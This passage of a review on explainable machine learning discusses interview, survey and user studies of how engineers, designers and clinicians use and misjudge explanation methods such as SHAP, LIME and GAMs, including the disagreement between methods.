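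The samples range from nine people to about fifty, and researchers found many of them through their own contacts. The interviews are therefore better for discovering which needs exist than for estimating how common each one is, which takes a survey. Employees of technology companies are also heavily represented. No study included interviews with loan applicants, patients or anyone else about decisions that a model had made about them, so the evidence here about their needs is second-hand.

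### Engineers are the main readers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organizations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. They hoped explanations would help them debug models, notice when the data had changed, answer customers and pass internal audits. The other thirty or so came from about twenty organizations, mostly members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practices for the industry. They described how their organizations used explanations and who read them.

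The people who read explanations were mostly machine learning engineers, who used them to check models before release. Of the paper's eight examples of explanations in use, five involved engineers, and the other three involved loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Nobody reported using global explanations outside research.

One company was training models to recognize drivers' facial expressions on video. Its model for detecting raised cheeks focused on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. Heatmaps helped engineers spot this kind of error in a single video. But they couldn't combine the heatmaps from 100 million frames into anything meaningful, so they struggled to find patterns in the model's mistakes.

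Organizations gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. Some explanations take too long to compute, and some could leak private data. Others are useless to the intended reader. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, expecting these to be similar drivers. Instead, the method kept finding very unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium.

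Organizations also tended to treat expert judgment as the standard for a correct explanation. A company that explains credit models for banks found that LIME's explanations often went against human intuition, unlike those based on Shapley values. LIME can also be distrusted on technical grounds, because its results depend on the random sample it draws. But a team that chooses a method by how well its explanations match expert opinion is selecting for explanations that seem plausible, which may not faithfully reflect how the model works.

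### Explanations as a way to persuade colleagues

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for an average of 52 minutes. Seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The researchers coded the transcripts and distinguished three roles:

- Model builders design and test the model.
- Model breakers look for problems with it. They include domain experts, product managers and auditors.
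- Model consumers use its output, for example to treat patients or handle loan requests.

One person can have more than one role. Since few interviewees were consumers, most of what the study reports about consumers comes from builders.

The work of explaining a model starts before it is built. In heavily regulated industries such as banking, some builders and auditors together document what each feature means and why using it won't break the law. While building the model, data scientists check it on test cases, look at which features matter most and compare versions. After release, people more often ask about single outputs, especially ones the user disagrees with.

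People in the same job can want different things from an explanation. When a bank's model turns down a business loan, the bank's representative has to justify the refusal to the customer. But representatives also want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. The main reason for a refusal may be something nobody can change, and explaining it would then justify the decision without helping the representative reverse it. The bank may also be concerned that explanations showing representatives how to get an approval could help them push weak applications past the model.

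Some interviewees cared more about the explanation than the prediction. One had modeled surgeons' future performance to learn which factors drive it. Another worked on a model that detects faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, and the person who stops it has to give a manager a reason.

Almost every interviewee mentioned trust, often meaning trust between colleagues. A data scientist in finance recalled gaining more freedom in choosing models by winning over the legal and compliance teams. A few interviewees implied that including an explanation could reassure people whatever its content. Bhatt and colleagues heard something similar from a research scientist, who said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability but that it sometimes became a formality.

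People do use explanations to persuade compliance teams, and the misleading bail explanations in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment would have worked very well for that purpose. An explanation can therefore be useful to the person presenting it even when it misleads the reader.

Builders can sometimes earn trust without explaining individual outputs. One interviewee's team constrained a model so that a higher grade average or law school admission test score could never lower an applicant's result. The team could then guarantee this to users, which it couldn't have done with an attribution.

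### Low satisfaction with the usual methods

Builders in these interviews often used SHAP and LIME but were uneasy about them. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed. SHAP was more consistent, but the interviewee didn't think that consistency was enough.

More recent interviews suggest that practice has changed less than one might expect. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* is based on interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies. They frequently used SHAP and LIME to understand how their models worked, and they typically adapted explanations for other people to what those people needed. They often had trouble communicating with non-technical colleagues and customers, and had no standard approach to follow.

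Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, a study of models that process text. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, with ten people from industry and five from universities. Eight had used SHAP and seven LIME, mostly on models that sort texts into categories. Interviewees said these methods are not feasible for large language models because the models are too large and complex.

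Eleven of the 15 interviewees (73%) said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Even if the 15 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. They were not a random sample, since most of the 94 experts the researchers contacted did not take part. The figure also includes the academics, so it doesn't measure satisfaction in industry.

Low satisfaction is consistent with the weak claim that existing general criteria are not enough, but it doesn't show whether different purposes need different criteria. The interviewees' suggestions don't settle this either, since some wanted standard benchmarks for comparing explanations and some wanted explanations tailored to each type of user.

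### Starting from the user's question

Designers have to choose an explanation method before they can show anyone an explanation. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, most of whom worked on different products. The researchers first made cards showing the kinds of question that existing methods can answer. Each participant listed the questions users ask about their product, then went through the cards and said which of those questions users asked.

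The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the categories on the cards. The other 46 included some that explanation methods rarely address, such as how the system changes over time and what experiences other people have had with it. The researchers added the more general ones to the list and published it as a question bank.

Questions about why the model gave a particular output came up for every product, and designers often ranked them most important. Users usually asked when an output surprised them, so they also wanted to know why the model hadn't given the one they expected. Attribution methods often don't explain this. A designer working on a tool for managing stock complained that LIME might attribute a poor sales forecast for a pair of trousers to their boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better.

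Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) followed up with *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, which matches each type of question to explanation methods. They tried the approach on a model that predicts which patients are at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. The table's questions under "Why", "How to be that", "How" and "Data" are paraphrased from one participant, and the other three are illustrative.

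| Type of question | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | What are this patient's main risk factors? | SHAP or LIME, or similar patients with the same prediction |
| Why not | Why isn't this patient rated low-risk? | The features that would have to change, or typical low-risk patients |
| How to be that | Can I adjust the patient's care to lower the risk? | A counterfactual explanation |
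| What if | What if the patient were ten years younger? | A tool or plot showing how the output changes with the input |
| How | What algorithm makes the predictions? | The most important features overall, or a set of rules that approximates the model |
| Data | Who was in the training data? | Documentation of the dataset |
| Performance | How reliable is this prediction? | Accuracy figures and the uncertainty of each prediction |

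The table is a useful starting point, but it is based on literature reviews and feedback from five data scientists and researchers. Nobody tested whether the suggested explanations answered the questions.

The doctor's question about adjusting care shows why that matters. A counterfactual explanation describes what would lower the model's risk score, but the doctor wants to know what would make the patient healthier. If the model has learned that people with many prescriptions tend to end up in the hospital, fewer prescriptions would lower the score, but stopping the patient's medicine could be dangerous. Answering that question requires evidence about what affects the patient's health. A chief scientist whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed called causal factors "the holy grail of explainability".

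### What clinicians want to know

The IBM designers were reporting on users' behalf, so their answers are worth comparing with what users say themselves. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. The clinicians all worked in academic medical centers or specialized institutes, and 18 of the 26 invited declined.

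Many of the clinicians' questions were about the model as a whole. They wanted to know which patients it had learned from, so they could judge whether it applied to the patient in front of them, and they wanted specific warnings about when not to use it. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong without this information. Doctors choosing an initial treatment for breast cancer got inadequate recommendations when they used a tool that estimates the risk of the cancer returning after treatment.

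The designers had repeatedly ranked questions about performance near the bottom, but the Dutch clinicians considered performance important. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the designers mainly objected to figures such as accuracy, which lay users find hard to interpret and can't act on. The clinicians had a similar complaint about the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, and wanted figures that related to clinical decisions. One AI expert suspected that most doctors assume a model's AUC applies to every patient, when the model may be much worse for some groups than others.

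*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, published by Mingels, Piehl and colleagues in November 2026, is a new analysis of the same 16 interviews, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings. This time the researchers asked how clinicians make sense of a model in practice, and found that some experiment with the inputs. For an unusually fit 80-year-old, one clinician would enter an age of 70 to see how a fitter patient might respond to the treatment.

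The clinician was asking a "what if" question, which seldom came up in the IBM interviews. The designers could recall only three user questions about changing the input or the outcome, perhaps because few products offered a way to answer them. A tool that makes such changes easy would correctly show how the model's output changes with age, but it could still mislead the doctor about the patient. The output for age 70 reflects the 70-year-olds in the training data, and a fit 80-year-old may respond differently from them.

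The clinicians also disagreed about how much they wanted to know. Some wanted more information about how developers had built and tested the model, while others found the existing information too technical. Many felt unable to check a model themselves and relied on developers and their institution's review process. A detailed explanation of each output would not help a doctor in that position much, since they may mainly need to know that someone competent has tested the model.

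*Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* reviews 21 qualitative case studies, a broader base of evidence against which to check this small sample. Clinicians commonly struggled to apply the tools' features to their own tasks. They mainly valued insights they couldn't get otherwise, such as the possible effects of an intervention. Some used the tools to reflect critically on a decision, and others relied on them more directly.

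### Why job titles predict needs poorly

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against turning these findings into a list with one explanation each for engineers, doctors and auditors, because a role combines what a person knows with what they are trying to do, and the two can vary separately.

They divide knowledge into three types: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A loan officer may know little about machine learning but a lot about credit, and an applicant may know from experience why people in their neighborhood have short credit histories. A single scale from novice to expert can't capture these differences. Dhaini and colleagues describe an engineer trying to interpret explanations of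 a model's decisions about medical texts. The engineer understands the method but may not understand the explanations without medical knowledge.

Suresh and colleagues describe needs on three levels. The top level contains the long-term goals of understanding and trusting the model. The middle level contains seven objectives, such as improving the model, justifying an action or contesting a decision. The bottom level contains specific tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. For example, checking a loan model for discrimination could help an engineer fix it, an auditor assess whether it complies with the law, or a lawyer contest a refusal.

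Grouping people by role can obscure differences and similarities in what they know and need. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnosis, but they have different medical knowledge and different decisions to make. An auditor may need the same detail about individual cases as an engineer but understand much less about machine learning. Their explanations should then have similar content, though the auditor's may need plainer language.

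The interviews also show that one person's needs can change. In Liao, Pribić and colleagues' hospital project, one participant first asked why a patient was at risk, then what could reduce the risk. When the interviewer asked what would make her comfortable using the system, she wanted to know about the algorithm and its training data, so that she could tell when to rely on her own experience instead. No single explanation in the table would give her all of this information.

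Job titles are still somewhat informative, since the engineers in these studies spent much of their time debugging. Suresh and colleagues developed their framework from existing literature and checked that it could describe the people and needs in 58 papers. They didn't measure whether it is better than a job title at predicting which explanation is most useful.

Their distinction affects how researchers should test the strong claim that different purposes need different criteria. If data scientists and loan officers did better with different explanations, researchers couldn't tell why, because the groups differ in both knowledge and purpose. To isolate the effect of purpose, researchers could give the same loan officers both explanations for two tasks, such as deciding an application and advising a refused applicant, and check whether the better explanation changed.

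## Surveys of practitioners, users and published research

Asking the same people about several purposes takes fewer resources than running an experiment. Liao and colleagues, whose six usage contexts appear in the earlier table about the loan model, did this in two surveys. The surveys measured how much people think each quality of an explanation matters, whereas the question bank from IBM records what users ask.

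### Rating the same criteria for different purposes

The first survey went to 35 experts in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers. Each expert considered one of five AI applications, such as evaluating loan requests, diagnosing patients or predicting which offenders will reoffend. For each usage context, the expert read a short description of a task and rated how much each of twelve criteria mattered for it, on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important".

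For the other survey, Liao and colleagues used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to recruit 32 end users who had financial investments. They answered questions about a system that gives investment advice. Most knew little about explainable AI, so they had some training first. For each criterion, they saw two explanations from a movie recommender and chose the one that met it better. Only people who got at least half of these right could continue. The participants did not rate model improvement, because most people on the site have never built models.

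The criteria include faithfulness, stability and compactness, along with four that need defining:

- Comprehensibility is how easy the explanation is to understand.
- Completeness is how much the explanation covers, either of what goes into an output or of the model's behavior in general. It has nothing to do with the mathematical property of the same name.
- Uncertainty communication is whether the explanation reflects how confident the model is.
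- Translucence is whether the explanation is open about its own limitations, such as the conditions under which it holds.

The other five are interactivity, actionability, personalization, novelty, and coherence with what the reader already knows. The table gives the average ratings for five of the twelve criteria, with both groups combined.

| Usage context | Faithfulness | Uncertainty | Stability | Comprehensibility | Completeness |
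|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment | 4.10 | 4.24 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 3.45 |
| Decision support | 4.22 | 4.31 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
| Adapting control | 4.31 | 4.34 | 4.09 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| Domain learning | 4.24 | 4.03 | 4.27 | 4.19 | 4.04 |
| Model auditing | 4.66 | 4.06 | 3.97 | 3.60 | 4.28 |
| All five contexts | 4.31 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 3.78 |

People's priorities changed with the purpose. They rated comprehensibility 0.79 points above completeness when the task was to find out what a system can do, but 0.68 points below it when the task was to audit the system. One expert commented that leaving out some details may help newcomers. Another thought that comprehensibility matters less to someone adjusting how a system works, because that person has time to think.

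Ratings of faithfulness varied much less. It ranked first overall and never lower than fourth out of twelve in any context. The experts rated it highest for model improvement, at 4.61, and clearly highest for auditing, at 4.66. For capability assessment, it scored below comprehensibility, at 4.10 against 4.24, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results fit the view that faithfulness is a minimum requirement for nearly every purpose, while the importance of other criteria varies.

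The averages are more useful here than the paper's main statistical test. Liao and colleagues report that the experts' ratings of the criteria depended significantly on the context, with a p-value of 0.038. However, they print the same F value (the statistic used to calculate a p-value) for this effect and for a different one. That F value would give a far smaller p-value here, so it is probably a misprint. They also found no significant differences between the five applications, but with about seven experts for each, they could easily have missed a real difference.

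For decision support, the end users rated faithfulness 4.31 and compactness only 2.84, the lowest of the twelve ratings. This fits poorly with Liao and colleagues' own example of a layperson who would give up some faithfulness for a shorter explanation. The end users rated comprehensibility 4.19, so they apparently wanted explanations that were easy to understand but didn't much mind how long they were. Across all contexts, experts rated compactness higher than end users did (3.45 against 2.98) and personalization lower (3.14 against 3.88). Designers who rely on their own sense of what readers want may therefore misjudge it.

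Both surveys collected opinions about imagined tasks, and nobody in either one used an explanation to audit a model or make a decision. People also rated each criterion separately, so they never had to trade one off against another. The survey defined faithfulness as the explanation being "truthful to how the AI gives recommendations", and few people would call truthfulness unimportant when they don't have to give up anything for it. The order might have been different if people had been made to choose between a more truthful explanation and a clearer one.

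### Turning ratings into weights

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights, so that a designer can score an explanation separately for each purpose. Suppose a designer scores two explanations from 0 to 1. A set of similar past cases gets 0.9 for comprehensibility and 0.2 for completeness, and a full list of rules gets 0.3 and 0.9. For capability assessment, the weighted scores are

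$$0.9 \times 4.24 + 0.2 \times 3.45 = 4.51 \quad \text{(cases)}$$

$$0.3 \times 4.24 + 0.9 \times 3.45 = 4.38 \quad \text{(rules)}$$

so the cases win narrowly. With the weights for auditing, the cases get 4.10 and the rules get 4.93, so the ranking changes with the purpose, as the strong claim predicts.

But the weights for different purposes are fairly similar, so the purpose changes which explanation scores higher only when the two are closely matched. If the cases scored 0.5 for completeness instead of 0.2, they would score higher for both purposes. The result also assumes that a rating of 4 means exactly twice the importance of a rating of 2, and nothing in the survey supports that assumption. Liao and colleagues advise caution about the numbers because the samples were small and opinions may not match behavior.

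### Preferences among actual explanations

People may find it easier to judge explanations they can see than a list of abstract criteria. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) reports two surveys at a car manufacturer. The company uses a model to recommend how much to contribute to a customer's repair costs as a gesture of goodwill. The first survey described several types of explanation in words. People agreed that all of them were useful and showed little preference. The researchers suspect that many had not understood the differences.

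In the second survey, 23 people saw four designs based on SHAP, with realistic cases. Eleven used the model's recommendations, six built models and six were in oversight roles such as management. About half chose the most popular design, a written explanation that ranked the features without showing how much each one contributed. All the groups generally preferred to look at individual cases, although the researchers had expected managers and business specialists to want an overview of the whole model.

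This is only weak evidence against designing a different explanation for each job, because a statistical test on groups of six would miss all but very large differences. The groups also agreed that the explanations increased their trust in the system, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions. Haas and colleagues warn that more trust could lead people to rely on the model too much.

Audiences may differ more when one has no professional training. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a news report from November 2026, describes a study that presented clinical scenarios to physicians and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations. Counterfactuals may appeal to patients because they suggest something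 to change, but patients' satisfaction doesn't show that the change would improve their health.

### Choosing and checking methods on real projects

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations to describe a recent project. About 71% of them worked at universities and 18% in industry, so the answers mostly reflect how researchers use these methods.

When asked why they had chosen an explanation method, respondents cited convenience more often than research evidence. They could give more than one reason, and 52.9% said the method was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and 29.4% said it had rigorous research behind it. Feature attribution was the most common type, but its 24 users named 16 different techniques. Some of that variety may reflect differences between projects, although 23.5% of respondents said they had not known which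 method to choose.

Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share in each case could plausibly be from about 29% to 61%.

The most common way to check whether an explanation was correct was to compare it with expert knowledge, which 44.1% did. This mainly checks plausibility, not faithfulness. About a third used a quantitative measure, and only four people ran a user study. Five did no check and assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

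Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped at least moderately with their goals, and only one said they hadn't helped at all. Since 15 people did not know how to check quality, at least seven of them must have found explanations helpful anyway. They might still be right, since even a misleading chart can lead an engineer to a real error in the data. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer the survey, and that Kaur and colleagues saw data scientists praise tools they had misunderstood.

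This optimism is compatible with the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, in which most people found their methods insufficient, because a method can help without being enough. Partial help may not be enough for complying with regulations, but only three of the 34 respondents in the survey had that goal.

The researchers left out nine other respondents who had used only readable models. All nine said these models had helped, and seven said they had helped significantly. That is a better result than for post-hoc explanations, but nine people are too few for a firm comparison, and their problems may have been simple enough for a readable model.

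### How often researchers test explanations on people

Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined 617 papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. About 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to include a user study.

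Other reviewers have produced very different figures, from under 1% to 100%.

| Who counted | Which papers | Number | Share with a study of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | Papers introducing an explanation method at twelve computer science conferences | 312 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Papers on explainability at three machine learning conferences | 617 | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Papers on explainability at one computer vision and one language conference | 187 | 19–20% |
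| Suh and colleagues | Papers containing keywords about explainability | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | User studies of explanations in healthcare | 82 | 100%, by design |

The first two rows cover different conferences, so they don't show that user studies have become half as common since 2020. The third row suggests that the choice of conference matters. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to 2025 papers from the computer vision conference CVPR and the language conference ACL, the share with user studies was close to Nauta and colleagues' figure. None of these figures covers research on human-computer interaction as a whole, where user studies are more common.

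What counts as an explainability paper also matters. About 19% of the 617 papers were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Many researchers in that area want to understand networks scientifically and do not promise to help a particular user, so the lack of a user study is a less serious weakness in their papers than in one that claims its explanations will help doctors.

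The 0.7% comes from Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers containing words related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 of these also contained terms suggesting that researchers had involved people in the evaluation, and 128 of the 253 described a human study. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

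If the true share were 22%, about 4,000 of those papers would contain a human study. The true share is probably lower than that, because a keyword search also finds papers that only mention explainability or apply an existing method. But the search could have missed studies that used different words for their participants. The 0.7% is the share of a very broad literature in which this search found a human study, and the true share may be well above it.

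The 11% is also uncertain because Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only a small sample of the language model's answers. They answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 88% of them. This check pooled all 20 questions, so it doesn't show how often the model was wrong about user studies. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, nearly half of the papers counted in the 11% would have no user study. The figure stayed between 9% and 11% across conferences, but a model that made the same kind of mistake everywhere would also produce steady figures.

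Despite these problems, automated tests are clearly more common in the general samples than tests on people. Among the 617 papers, claims to test faithfulness outnumbered claims of user studies by about five to one.

### What the user studies in healthcare cover

The number of user studies reveals little about what researchers tested in them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a real model, and excludes studies in which humans had made up the predictions. Of the 274 healthcare papers that reached the last round of screening, 84 contained no user study.

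The participants were often suited to the task, since 75 of the 82 studies included users with formal medical training. Domain experts were much less common in Nauta and colleagues' sample, although the healthcare reviewers had excluded papers with unsuitable participants. Only three studies examined how patients with a particular condition responded to explanations.

Many of the studies were also small. The average was 34.5 participants, but about half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. A study that small could miss a useful improvement in decisions or overestimate one that appeared by chance.

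Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues sorted the studies into the six usage contexts from Liao and colleagues. Fifty studies concerned decision support, 24 capability assessment, nine domain learning, three model improvement and one auditing. None concerned adapting control. Faithfulness had its clearest lead in the ratings for auditing, so people's priorities were most distinctive for a purpose that healthcare researchers have hardly tested.

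These numbers add up to 87, which means at most five of the 82 studies covered more than one purpose. Only four of the 82 explicitly compared different explanation methods, so at most four could have tested whether the best method changes with the purpose.

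## Observing data scientists with explanation tools

Most survey respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' study found explanations helpful, although many didn't know how to check them. Watching people work is a better test of whether explanations help, especially if the researchers know in advance what the explanation should reveal. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues put faults into a dataset and observed whether data scientists found them with a GAM or with SHAP.

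### Faults planted in a census dataset

To choose realistic faults, the researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built these problems into Adult Income, a public dataset from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

Eleven data scientists each got the data, a trained model, one explanation tool and a short tutorial on it. Six used a GAM, and five used SHAP on a model made of many decision trees that was about as accurate as the GAM. After exploring on their own, they answered ten questions, six of them about the problems from the interviews. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

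| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in four uneven groups | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about using the 1994 model on current data | 10 of 11 |
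| Too few cases for debugging | A request to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Most of the problems they noticed were in the last two rows, where the question itself encouraged doubt. The eleven participants had 44 chances in total to notice the four faults hidden in the data, and they did so 11 times. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

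### The spike at age 38

Filling in missing ages with the average is common, but the researchers did it only for people with high incomes. Suppose the data contains 10,000 high earners, 300 of them aged 38, and 700 lower earners aged 38. At first, 30% of the 38-year-olds are high earners. Changing the age of a random tenth of the high earners to 38 adds about 970 people to the 300, which raises the share to 64%. A model trained on this data learns that people aged 38 are unusually likely to earn a lot, so the plot for age has a spike at 38.

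One participant who saw the spike in the GAM's plot said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test could not expose the fault because it used the same altered ages the model was trained on.

The plot was faithful, since the model did give higher scores to people aged 38. The participants mistook a fact about the model for a fact about incomes, and a more faithful explanation would not have prevented that. They needed a reason to ask why 38 would differ so much from the ages around it.

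Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others were skeptical of their tool and used it less, in one case because it wasn't clear how SHAP calculated its values.

### Rearranged feature names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. They randomly assigned each person to the GAM or SHAP, and to normal or manipulated charts. In the manipulated charts, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features looked like the most important.

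People who used the GAM answered more questions about the charts correctly than people who used SHAP. They were also more confident in their understanding and found the work less demanding. Rearranging the names didn't affect these results, which is unsurprising because people can find the third-longest bar whatever its label. The differences between the GAM and SHAP groups can't be attributed to the explanation method alone, because the two tools also had different underlying models and chart designs.

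Only 5.6% of people could accurately describe the axis showing the scores in a local explanation, and 1.9% could do so for a global one. About half did not understand these axes at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

The rearranged names lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, and those who saw the manipulated GAM charts were more skeptical than those who saw the manipulated SHAP charts. But few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. The manipulation didn't significantly change how many did, or how ready people thought the model was for release. Across all four groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness above the neutral point. One person who had seen manipulated SHAP charts concluded that the high predicted income "makes actual sense" after putting together a story about an educated, married, full-time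 worker.

### Over-trust compared with what?

Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust and misuse explanation tools. Both studies provide good evidence for this, but the conclusion groups together several different mistakes. Some people believed the rearranged charts, which were false, while others accepted the spike at 38, which accurately explained a bad model. Others were willing to release the model because its performance figures looked good, which has little to do with explanations. The conclusion also omits that the false charts made people less confident in the model, and that people with more machine learning experience were less willing to release it.

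Everyone in both studies had an explanation tool, so the results can't show whether the tools made people less careful. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the missing comparison by randomly assigning 119 practitioners to five groups, one of which had an ordinary notebook for analyzing data and no explanation tool. Participants explored data on the passengers of the Titanic and a model that predicts who survived, and answered questions about both.

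People with static charts from a GAM or SHAP spent about a fifth as long on the task as the group without a tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. For example, the user has to say what change would reverse the model's prediction that a 37-year-old first-class passenger will survive. A much cheaper ticket would reverse it, but raising the age to 70 would not, because traveling first class offsets the effect of age. Changing the age can still seem plausible because the age chart shows that older passengers were less likely to survive.

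This is stronger evidence of harm than the 2020 studies provide, although how much the harm matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a quick impression of a dataset might accept somewhat worse answers in a fifth of the time, but someone deciding whether to release a medical model should not.

### When two methods disagree

Each participant in these studies saw one explanation method. At work, data scientists often run several and have to decide what to do when the results differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanations in their jobs. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods had often disagreed.

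Almost all of them thought it made no sense to compare the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's Shapley values measure different things. They instead looked at whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Two of them compare the *k* most important features in explanations A and B:

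$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{\text{number of features in the same position in both lists}}{k}$$

Suppose SHAP and LIME give these top three features for the refused loan applicant, with signs showing whether each feature raised or lowered the score.

| Position | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (−) | Missed payments (−) |
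| 2 | Debt (−) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Income (+) | Years in job (+) |

Missed payments and income are in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only missed payments are in the same position, so rank agreement is 1/3. The methods also differ on whether income helped or hurt the applicant, which neither measure captures. A third measure, sign agreement, accounts for this by counting only shared features with the same sign, and it is also 1/3 here.

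The value of 2/3 is the lowest possible, because the loan model has only four features and any two lists of three must share at least two. Having few features also inflates feature agreement in one of the study's main tests, which compared the top five of seven features in COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending. Two random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 71% there, but a rank agreement of only 14%.

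Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Those pairs may still have usually agreed, and some pairs were consistently close. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, the methods disagreed more, with rank agreement below 10% for most pairs.

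On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top features when the features were whole regions of a picture. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

One data scientist in the interviews had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted toward refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing it. Such a disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation method is wrong, since the two may describe how the model behaves on different sets of inputs near the one being explained. But anyone who has to explain the refusal to a customer needs to know which explanation to use.

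### Choosing between explanations

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. About half of the participants were academics, and the researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so the responses don't show how often explanations conflict in ordinary work.

When people saw explanations disagree, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was available, and Gradient times Input, a method based on the model's slope, only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Some said only that LIME and SHAP are the methods for tabular data. Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

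None of these common reasons is about what the explanation is for. The study's design may be partly responsible, since participants were asked which explanation they would rely on without being told what they would use it for. They could answer "it depends", but they had no purpose to base a choice on.

The paper also reports that 86% of the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements at work used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve the disagreements. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two suggested measures such as faithfulness.

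Those two had the most principled answer, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are so many measures of faithfulness that a user still doesn't know how to proceed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

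### Letting people explore the model

All the explanations so far were fixed charts, except those that participants made themselves in the notebooks. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut*, an interactive tool for exploring GAMs, and watched 12 data scientists use it. The tool shows a curve for each feature, a table of the data, and a chart that breaks down a single prediction. Selecting a case in one view updates the others.

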